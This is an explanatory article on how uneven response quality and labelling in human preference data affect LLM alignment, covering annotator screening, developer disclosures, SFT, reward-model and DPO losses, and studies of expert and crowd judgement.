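# Why response quality varies in human preference data, and what that does to training

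## Who writes the responses in preference data, and how models learn from them

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use them to turn a large language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions usefully and safely. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pre-training. The next stage, called alignment or post-training, relies on far smaller datasets of responses that people wrote, edited or chose.

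*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that pre-training is not enough because the people who wrote the training text had very different goals and skills. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but write code like that of the rare good programmer. Developers rely on alignment data to pick out the better work. But the people and models that produce alignment data also differ in ability, so the same problem recurs on a smaller scale.

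Response quality varies for two main reasons. The first is that annotators, the people whom developers pay to write, edit or compare responses, differ in skill. A hospital pharmacist and a student doing piecework online, for example, will not give the same answer to a question about medicines. The second is that human work is expensive, which gives developers a reason to combine human-labelled examples with generated ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs roughly 70 to 130 times as much as a generated one. Evidence on how uneven responses are comes from developers' own records, measurements of annotators, field studies and journalism. Evidence on how this unevenness affects a model comes from mathematical theory and controlled experiments, and other studies test remedies.

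### One question, four ways to make a pair

Suppose a user asks, "I take warfarin. Can I use ibuprofen for my back pain?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good response includes that warning and advice to ask a pharmacist or doctor first. "Yes, as long as you take it with food" would be a poor response.

The most direct way to get a response is to pay someone to write it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote responses to prompts from customers and to prompts of their own. Each response is a demonstration, an example for the model to imitate. Adding a worse response to the same prompt turns the demonstration into a preference pair. *Aligning Large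 Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's late assignment. The demonstration is a polite email to the professor with a new deadline, and the worse response is the advice "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that label the human-written response as chosen and a model's output as rejected, without anybody comparing the two. If a tired contractor wrote "yes, with food" and the model's output contained the bleeding warning, such a rule would label the worse response as chosen.

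A person can also revise a draft. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators write feedback on each generated response. A separate pool of editors then revised the response using feedback from the three annotators who agreed most. On the warfarin question, an annotator might note that the draft omits the bleeding risk, and an editor would add it. The edited version serves as the chosen response and the original draft as the rejected one. In other pairs, the rejected response is a bad edit, in which the editor ignored the feedback and followed a personal opinion. Wang and colleagues left out drafts that most annotators found perfect, because there was nothing to improve, and drafts that most found unhelpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes a variant in which a language model writes a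 critique of the draft to help the person revising it.

Sometimes people write no responses and only choose between them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 17 language models and showed them to annotators two at a time. The annotators marked one as slightly better, better or much better, or said that neither was valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine outputs at once, which is quicker because one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

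In the last arrangement, models do everything. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write a conversation, including the user's side, and produce two candidate responses to the final turn. A second, larger model compared the candidates 32 times, in shuffled order so that neither gained from appearing first, and the majority choice became the label.

### Human-written or only human-labelled

"Human preference data" can mean text that people wrote or text that they only compared or rated. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, count both HelpSteer3-Preference and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) as human data. Language models wrote every response in HelpSteer3-Preference. In SHP, Reddit users wrote the responses, and other users' votes supply the labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention two more widely used datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.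 Language models wrote the responses in both. People labelled HH-RLHF, an early collection of dialogues from the developer Anthropic, while AI labelled UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | What supplied the label |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users | Votes of other users |
| HH-RLHF | Language models | Crowd workers' choices |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 language models | Choices of three to five annotators per pair |
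| HelpSteer3 edit pairs | Language models, with revisions by annotators | A rule: a good edit beats a bad edit or an unchanged draft |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-4, an OpenAI model |
| Banerjee and colleagues' generated data | One language model | A second language model |

An annotator's skill affects the quality of a response only if the annotator writes it. A pharmacist who compares two generated answers about warfarin can only choose between them, so if both are bad, the chosen answer is bad too. Generated text also varies in quality. The 17 models behind HelpSteer3-Preference include one with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and another with 340 billion.

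### Poor responses, wrong labels and honest disagreement

Researchers often call preference data noisy, a word that covers three different conditions, one of which is uneven response quality. Suppose an ideal examiner scores answers to the warfarin question out of ten. In one pair, a pharmacist's careful response scores 9 and a vaguer one scores 6. In another, the responses score 5 and 2. Both pairs are labelled correctly, and both have a quality gap (the difference between the chosen and rejected responses) of 3, but the preferred answer in the second pair is mediocre. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separate the quality of the chosen response from the gap, in some experiments by raising that quality while keeping the gap the same.

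A wrong label is a different fault because it marks the worse response as better. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction may pick "yes, with food" because it is short and sounds confident. Inattention and unclear instructions can also produce wrong labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, use "noise" only for wrong labels and define it as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. Agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee good labels, since people can share an error or follow the same bad rule. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which researchers pursued agreement so intently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

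Sometimes annotators disagree and none of them is wrong. One wants two sentences about warfarin and ibuprofen, while another wants the mechanism, the symptoms of bleeding and a list of alternatives. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort disagreements in two datasets by cause and give an example of each. When the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators split over length, as one response had 356 words and the other 53. Another prompt, which told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, could be read in two ways. One response was a self-description in the server's voice, and the other was a command prompt ready for input.

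The amount of disagreement does not show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues include factual errors among the causes, because one annotator may spot an error that another misses, or may think it more serious. Wang and colleagues removed a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference if even the three annotators closest to one another differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had overlooked something important. This filter removes disagreements caused by taste along with those caused by mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes a more useful distinction between systematic and random variation. A model can learn an annotator's consistent preference for short answers, but a lapse of attention leaves no such pattern to learn.

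### How a model learns from demonstrations and pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. Like the other methods below, it works by minimising a loss, a number that shrinks as the model comes closer to the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstration, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those parameters produces $y$ in reply to $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens (words and word fragments) in the response. The loss falls as the demonstrations become more probable. The formula has no term for the quality of $y$, so the pharmacist's answer and "yes, with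 food" count equally. Zeng and colleagues call the source of the demonstrations the "expert", which may be a person or a strong model, but whether it is really an expert depends on whoever collected the data.

To learn from pairs, one needs a link between how good two responses are and which of them a person picks. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

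$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the examiner's marks for the warfarin answers were rewards, the pair marked 9 and 6 and the pair marked 5 and 2 would have the same 95% probability, and the labels would not show which pair had the better answers.

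A reward model is a language model that returns a score instead of text. Developers fit it to preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser) and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning follows: the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model.

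This standard version treats all annotators as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues object that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and describe a version that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability number for each annotator. At a reliability of 1, an annotator picks a response with a reward 3 higher 95% of the time, as in the standard version. At 0.1, the annotator picks it 57% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

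Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the same goal, a high reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The ideal model $\pi$ for that goal has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

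$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward factor $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute cheaply, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, yields the DPO loss:

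$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss falls as this value rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Banerjee and colleagues run SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the same pairs, so the model learns from each chosen response in both stages.

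A single DPO update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update is stronger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. This helps when the label is right, but if an annotator marked "yes, with food" as the better answer and training has already moved the model towards the bleeding warning, the mislabelled pair gets extra weight.

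## What developers disclose about writers, vendors and costs

Developers are best placed to know who wrote their training responses and how good those responses were, but their most detailed accounts date from 2022 to 2024 and so describe older practice. When a developer changes how it collects data, it rarely trains a second model on the old data for comparison, so outsiders learn what its staff noticed and decided but seldom how much the decision mattered.

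### Two ways of choosing annotators in 2022

OpenAI recruited the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs by quality, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often these judgements matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked each response from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final selection by judgement.

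The writing test covered tact more than knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about warfarin could earn a 6 for a considerate reply to an upsetting message. The demonstrations that the contractors later wrote were often very short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts they had made up themselves and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. A classification task may need only one word, but an answer about warfarin that explains the bleeding risk would hardly fit in 18 tokens.

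Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, unscreened group from the same vendors. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. Screening therefore didn't make annotators more consistent, but it wasn't meant to. It selected people who agreed with the researchers and noticed sensitive content, and people who notice more may find more to disagree about. Neither percentage measures how often the annotators chose the better response.

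Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much it matters whose choices a reward model learns from. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the omitted group 69.6% of the time. Individual habits of comparison therefore made only a small difference among these screened contractors. The test did not cover the responses the contractors wrote.

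OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but reversed that order for its final evaluations. A response could therefore be preferred in the training data but lose under the standard used to evaluate the finished model.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic selected its crowd workers. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. They spot-checked the workers' writing, which was easier than checking their labels, and did not filter workers by label agreement. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, a site for online piecework, where about 20 workers produced some 80% of the early material. The researchers kept the workers whose dialogues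 were sophisticated and varied.

When Anthropic later compared the workers' choices with its researchers' own, they matched about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic described this agreement as poor relative to similar work. The figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement between contractors on different prompts. The two papers do not show whether screening for agreement produces better data.

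Whether 63% is a failure depends on the role the workers were meant to play. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that technical reports often give partial reasons for such design choices, or none. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model.) Coyne distinguishes three roles: annotators may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about facts or about a community's views, or exercise authority as a representative sample of the public. OpenAI's comparison with researchers' rankings suits annotators who stand in for the designers, and 63% is poor by that standard. If Anthropic wanted to learn what the public finds helpful, disagreement with its staff matters less, but 20 prolific workers on one site would be a poor sample.

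Anthropic's workers wrote the user's side of each conversation and chose between model-written responses, so response quality depended on the model in use. The helpfulness data contain 44,000 comparisons from an early model and 52,000 from a stronger system, in which a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) usually picked the best of 16 attempts. Another 22,000 involve later models that Anthropic updated roughly every week. The researchers think the workers probably improved during the project too, which makes it harder to attribute later gains to the models alone.

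The workers were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. That weakness also affects another Anthropic finding, that crowd workers preferred the model's responses to those written by hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The paper advises caution about this result, which may not carry over to real tasks. Still, by 2022 Anthropic had reason to doubt that paying people to write was the best way to get good responses.

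### Llama 2 and the case against written demonstrations

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's account of its chat model, contains the clearest statement by a developer that uneven writing affects training. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public datasets of demonstrations, but judged that many third-party examples lacked quality and variety, particularly for teaching a model to hold a conversation. It set aside millions of them and used several thousand better ones from its own vendors, and the results "notably improved". Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations.

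This change altered the number of demonstrations, the people who wrote them, their quality and how closely they resembled a conversation, all at once. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for the model before and after, so the share of the improvement that came from quality is unknown. They also report that different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different" model performance, but they name no vendor and don't quantify the difference. Their remark is still a first-hand observation that differences between sources of responses can affect the finished model.

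To check the vendors' work, Meta compared 180 human-written responses with responses from the model trained on such examples, and found that the model's were often competitive. It then moved its annotation budget towards preference comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration.

Touvron and colleagues explain this choice by saying that even proficient annotators vary significantly in how they write, and that a model trained on their demonstrations learns that variety, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". They add that the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators limit the model's performance.

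The training method supports the claim about poor examples, because the SFT loss does not account for quality. A model that fits the data well will therefore sometimes reproduce the bad examples, and theorists have since made this result precise. The claim about a cap has much weaker support. Touvron and colleagues report no experiment in which they varied the skill of the best annotators and measured where the model stopped improving. Their check of 180 examples shows that the model often matched the annotators, but not whether it could surpass them. A model also has knowledge from pre-training that no annotator supplied.

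They argue that comparing responses avoids both problems. People can judge paintings that they could not paint, and annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare than when they write. The reward model learns to give the worst responses low scores, and reinforcement learning then removes them. As evidence, they chart successive versions of the model, and the worst answers gradually disappear. The later versions also used more preference data, so the chart doesn't show whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have helped less.

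A preference label can be correct even when the preferred response is not good, as when two responses score 5 and 2 out of ten. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs. Both were safe in 47%, and only the chosen response was safe in the remaining 18%. Meta excluded pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Meta also recorded how large annotators thought the quality gap was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". The answers made a considerable difference to what a reward model could learn. On test pairs about helpfulness, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called it significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible. Touvron and colleagues added the rating to the reward model's loss:

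$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when annotators saw a bigger difference between two responses, so the reward model must score those responses further apart to achieve the same loss. The margin improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for clearly different responses.

By this stage, much of Meta's training text came from models. For each prompt, the largest version of Llama 2-Chat generated several responses and the reward model picked the best one. Meta then fine-tuned both the largest version and the smaller ones on the selected responses. People hadn't written these responses, but they had influenced the selection by making the comparisons used to train the reward model.

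### Baichuan's division of labour

The Chinese developer Baichuan combined the two kinds of human work in 2024. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, models of different sizes write several responses to a prompt. A reward model or a language model acting as judge then selects a set that ranges from poor to good. Software sorts prompts by type and sends each one to a specialised annotator, who ranks the responses. If even the best falls short of Baichuan's standard, the annotator edits it. For the warfarin question, someone with medical knowledge would rank the drafts and, if none mentioned bleeding, add a warning about it to the best one.

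Under this arrangement, people write responses only where the models have failed. The report says that expecting annotators always to produce high-quality responses is "unrealistic and uneconomical", a claim it makes only about tasks that require expertise or creativity. For these tasks, Baichuan also filtered public sources for strong essays, advertising copy and popular posts, then had a model write a prompt to which each text would be a fitting response.

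In mathematics, annotators sometimes left out intermediate steps that the model being trained needed to learn. Baichuan therefore gave a language model the reference answer and asked it to write out the full solution. Because reference answers can be wrong, Baichuan told the language model to treat them as 95% likely to be correct.

For preference pairs, annotators gave each response an absolute score as well as a rank, covering helpfulness, fluency and safety. If every response to a prompt scored badly, the prompt went to an editor. Baichuan used the scores in training too, by adding a term to the reward model's loss:

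$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - \hat r_w\big)^2 + \big(r_\phi(x,y_l) - \hat r_l\big)^2\Big]$$

$\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the annotators' rescaled scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The ordinary loss does not distinguish a pair that scores 9 and 6 from one that scores 5 and 2. The new term does this by penalising a reward model that scores the mediocre winner in the second pair as high as the good winner in the first. Baichuan used only the ordinary loss, with $\alpha$ set to zero, for outside datasets without absolute scores, such as HH-RLHF and SHP.

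Baichuan reports that the new loss makes the reward model more robust, and that the whole alignment process improved users' experience by 17% to 28% across several abilities. That process also included changes to prompts, training methods and the merging of models. Baichuan does not describe a comparison model trained on responses that annotators wrote from scratch, so readers cannot tell whether ranking and editing produced the gain.

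### Pools of models replace writers

By then, researchers without a large company's budget had removed people from the process almost entirely. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued in *UltraFeedback* that money, time and annotators' knowledge severely limit human data, which had kept existing preference datasets small or confined to particular tasks. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human-labelled data.

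Cui and colleagues deliberately chose models of uneven quality, from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Alpaca-7B. They included several sizes of the same model family because, if one style of writing always came from the best model, a reward model could learn to recognise the style and ignore the quality. With large and small models from the same family, similar prose appears in both good and bad responses. Researchers could now control the kind of variation that Meta regretted in its human writers by choosing which models to include.

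GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, so it sometimes scored its own responses. Cui and colleagues tested the scores against human judgement by training a reward model on them alone. The model matched people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding other open datasets, three of them human-labelled, raised the average to 71.0%. Much of that increase may have occurred because the added data came from the same collections as three of the test sets. On the fourth, comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project that the team kept out of training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

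Later projects adopted the method. For Tülu 3, an openly documented model released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used a pool of strong models to write responses and a language model to judge them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) cites both projects as precedents for its own pool of 30 models from 12 families. These models range from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, a spread chosen to make the responses diverse in content and quality. Even where people still supply the labels, as in HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), models write the responses.

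These disclosures are unusually precise, because other researchers can use a list of models to generate similar data, which they couldn't do with a description of 40 contractors. But they come mostly from research projects, and companies selling the most capable models disclose far less.

### Pay, budgets and missing information

Firms still buy human work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies such as Turing and Mercor have started supplying it and that Meta bought a stake in Scale AI. The Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve cover how developers acquired their data, including the largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people producing it, and those people's pay, location and legal protections. Two of the twelve cover the source and purpose of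 synthetic data.

The 13 companies scored 31% on average for data acquisition. IBM scored 100%, AI21 Labs 92%, Writer 58%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI 0%. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that secrecy is largely a company's choice. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to withhold information about training data, but IBM still disclosed everything the Index covers on data acquisition.

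OpenAI and Meta disclose less than they used to. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers published extracts from their contractors' instructions, the screening criteria and the results of a survey of the contractors. For the later model o3, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company zero for transparency about both its instructions to data workers and its labour practices. Meta reported the exact number of demonstrations used to train Llama 2 but released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

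The Index's overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues made several questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. A better sign of reluctance is that 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's page for the Index. The Index team compiled reports for six of the companies from public material. A low score therefore means that a company has not published enough, and does not measure how carefully it checks its data in private.

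Pay is among the things developers disclose least. The 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey generally thought their pay was fair, but their answers don't show how much they earned. Anthropic found that hourly pay, which Upwork made easy, was better for encouraging very high-quality conversations, while Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster. It also raised pay for work with slower models after workers complained. These details suggest that how a developer pays can affect quality, though Anthropic reported no trial comparing hourly and per-task pay.

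None of this shows what a general annotator or a specialist earned in 2025 or 2026. The Index awards a point to a company that explains how it compensates data workers, but it does not compile pay rates. Banerjee and colleagues' cost comparison doesn't give wages either, because the price of a human-labelled example also depends on how long the work takes.

Developers disclose budgets almost as rarely. Only IBM and Writer told the Index what their flagship models cost. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. The $2 million covers computing as well as any human work, so IBM spent at most that much on annotators at this stage for this one small model.

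The Index covers who supplied the data, under what instructions and on what terms, but a company could get full marks without disclosing how it screened its annotators or how much their work varied. Field studies and journalists have also found some annotators secretly using AI to write their responses, and a vendor's name wouldn't show whether its annotators had done this.

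## How much annotators and experts differ in skill: measurements

Judging responses and writing them are different skills. Researchers have measured judgement more directly, because they can compare an annotator's label with a reference label or another person's label. An open-ended response has no single correct version, so someone has to judge it, and measurements of writing skill therefore include the judges' errors.

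### Crowd workers and reference labels

Some older datasets record which worker gave each label, along with a reference label that researchers treat as correct. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses four of these datasets to test a training method that learns each worker's reliability.

| Question | Possible labels | Annotators | Agreement with the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
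| Is this Wikipedia comment a personal attack? | 2 | 4,048 crowd workers | 0.09 to 1.00 |
| Is this Wikipedia comment toxic, neutral or healthy? | 3 | 4,301 crowd workers | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 2 | 203 crowd workers | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| Which emotion, if any, does this Reddit comment express? | 7 | 82 trained raters | Much the same for all raters |

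Guessing between two labels gives an agreement of about 0.5, so a worker who scores 0.09 over many comments is not guessing. That worker can tell attacks from ordinary comments but is giving the opposite label, perhaps after misreading the instructions. Luck can also produce extreme scores. Someone who guesses on five comments gets all five wrong about 3% of the time, and a crowd of 4,000 may include many people who labelled only a few. The ranges therefore show that very unreliable workers exist, but not how common they are.

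The trained raters in the last row worked on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments. Ghiasvand and colleagues included it as a control, because a method that distinguishes good annotators from bad ones should not help when all are about equally good. Training may have made these raters more uniform, but there were also fewer of them, and their task was different. In all four datasets, annotators sorted texts into categories. The same workers might differ more or less in skill when choosing the better of two long responses.

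### How well experts judge responses

Developers often treat experts' choices as the standard for other annotators. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%. Given the details of the two tests, these figures don't show that ordinary people are a better substitute for experts than a model is.

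The "experts" were well-educated in-house staff with several rounds of annotation training, not professionals such as pharmacists. They and annotators from the general public judged 209 pairs of responses, marking the first response as better, worse or equal. The two groups gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of the pairs. In most of the other disagreements, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie.

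For the AI test, staff picked 85 pairs, mainly ones on which the two human groups had disagreed. On these difficult pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the trained staff 64% of the time and with the public annotators 44% of the time. The 70% figure comes from the full set, which included the easy pairs. Neither test shows that the trained staff were right.

To find out whether experts are right, researchers need pairs in which one response is better by design. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, made such pairs for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or preparing questions for a first meeting with a client. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the responses.

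The lawyers chose between two responses on some tasks and scored each response against a rubric on others. Each rubric was a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. When choosing directly, the lawyers picked the response from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When using a rubric, they scored that response higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than guessing. The rubric also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation versus 1.9 minutes for a direct choice.

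The difference between the two methods widened when Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.91 for direct choices and 0.15 for rubrics. Pooling cancels mistakes that lawyers make independently, but not those caused by omissions in a shared rubric. On about three-quarters of the rubric criteria, responses from different levels earned the same points. A developer could therefore conclude that the same lawyers were fairly reliable or almost useless, depending on which method it used.

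Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between responses small, so the 66.9% does not measure the limit of the lawyers' ability. Another model, GPT-5.4, could tell excellent from good responses in only 69 of 100 pairs. Some other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, raised agreement to as much as 90%, but the researchers worried that those pairs would be too easy.

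Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the pairs, the response from the higher level was also the longer one, so a lawyer who always picked the longer response would have scored almost perfectly. To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent response and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally picked the excellent response in 70.3% of these pairs, but they picked it in 43.7% when the weaker response was longer.

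A simple model divides the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. If the responses had been equally long, the lawyers would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time. About two-thirds of their original advantage over guessing is associated with length, though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 12 people. Some of $L$ may not be bias, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting a weaker response at greater length may have improved it.

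The more experienced lawyers did not agree with the intended order more often. Lawyers with at most seven years of practice picked the higher level about 74% of the time, while the seven lawyers with at least 20 years did so 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, less impressed by length, or more interested in qualities that the prompts did not vary. Their group is too small to show that judgement declines with age, but the result is a reason for caution about using seniority as a measure of judgement.

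### How well professionals write

The most direct way to measure differences in writing skill would be to have many professionals answer the same questions and other professionals compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. Recent studies mostly compare professionals with models, so they show differences among professionals only indirectly.

OpenAI built the broadest of these comparisons, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to create tasks from their own work and supply the finished product. The tasks took an average of seven hours and included slide decks and spreadsheets as well as text. For 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's work with models' work without being told which was which, though a model's style could still reveal it. Claude Opus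 4.1, the best of the models tested, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals kept a narrow lead in October 2025, but OpenAI's models had been improving steadily with each release, and newer models have since replaced those in the test.

By 2026, models had scored higher than physicians on at least one test of written answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes OpenAI's HealthBench Professional as a set of 525 conversations between a clinician and a model, where the task is to write the next response. Physicians wrote a rubric for each case, and scores are out of 100 and adjusted for length. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff.

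Not every model did better than the physicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 without the clinical product, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. It also notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. However, about a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models. The scores also call for caution because they are based on rubrics, which did poorly at separating good legal work from mediocre work in JudgmentBench. A physician who gives a sound answer still loses marks for leaving out points listed in the rubric.

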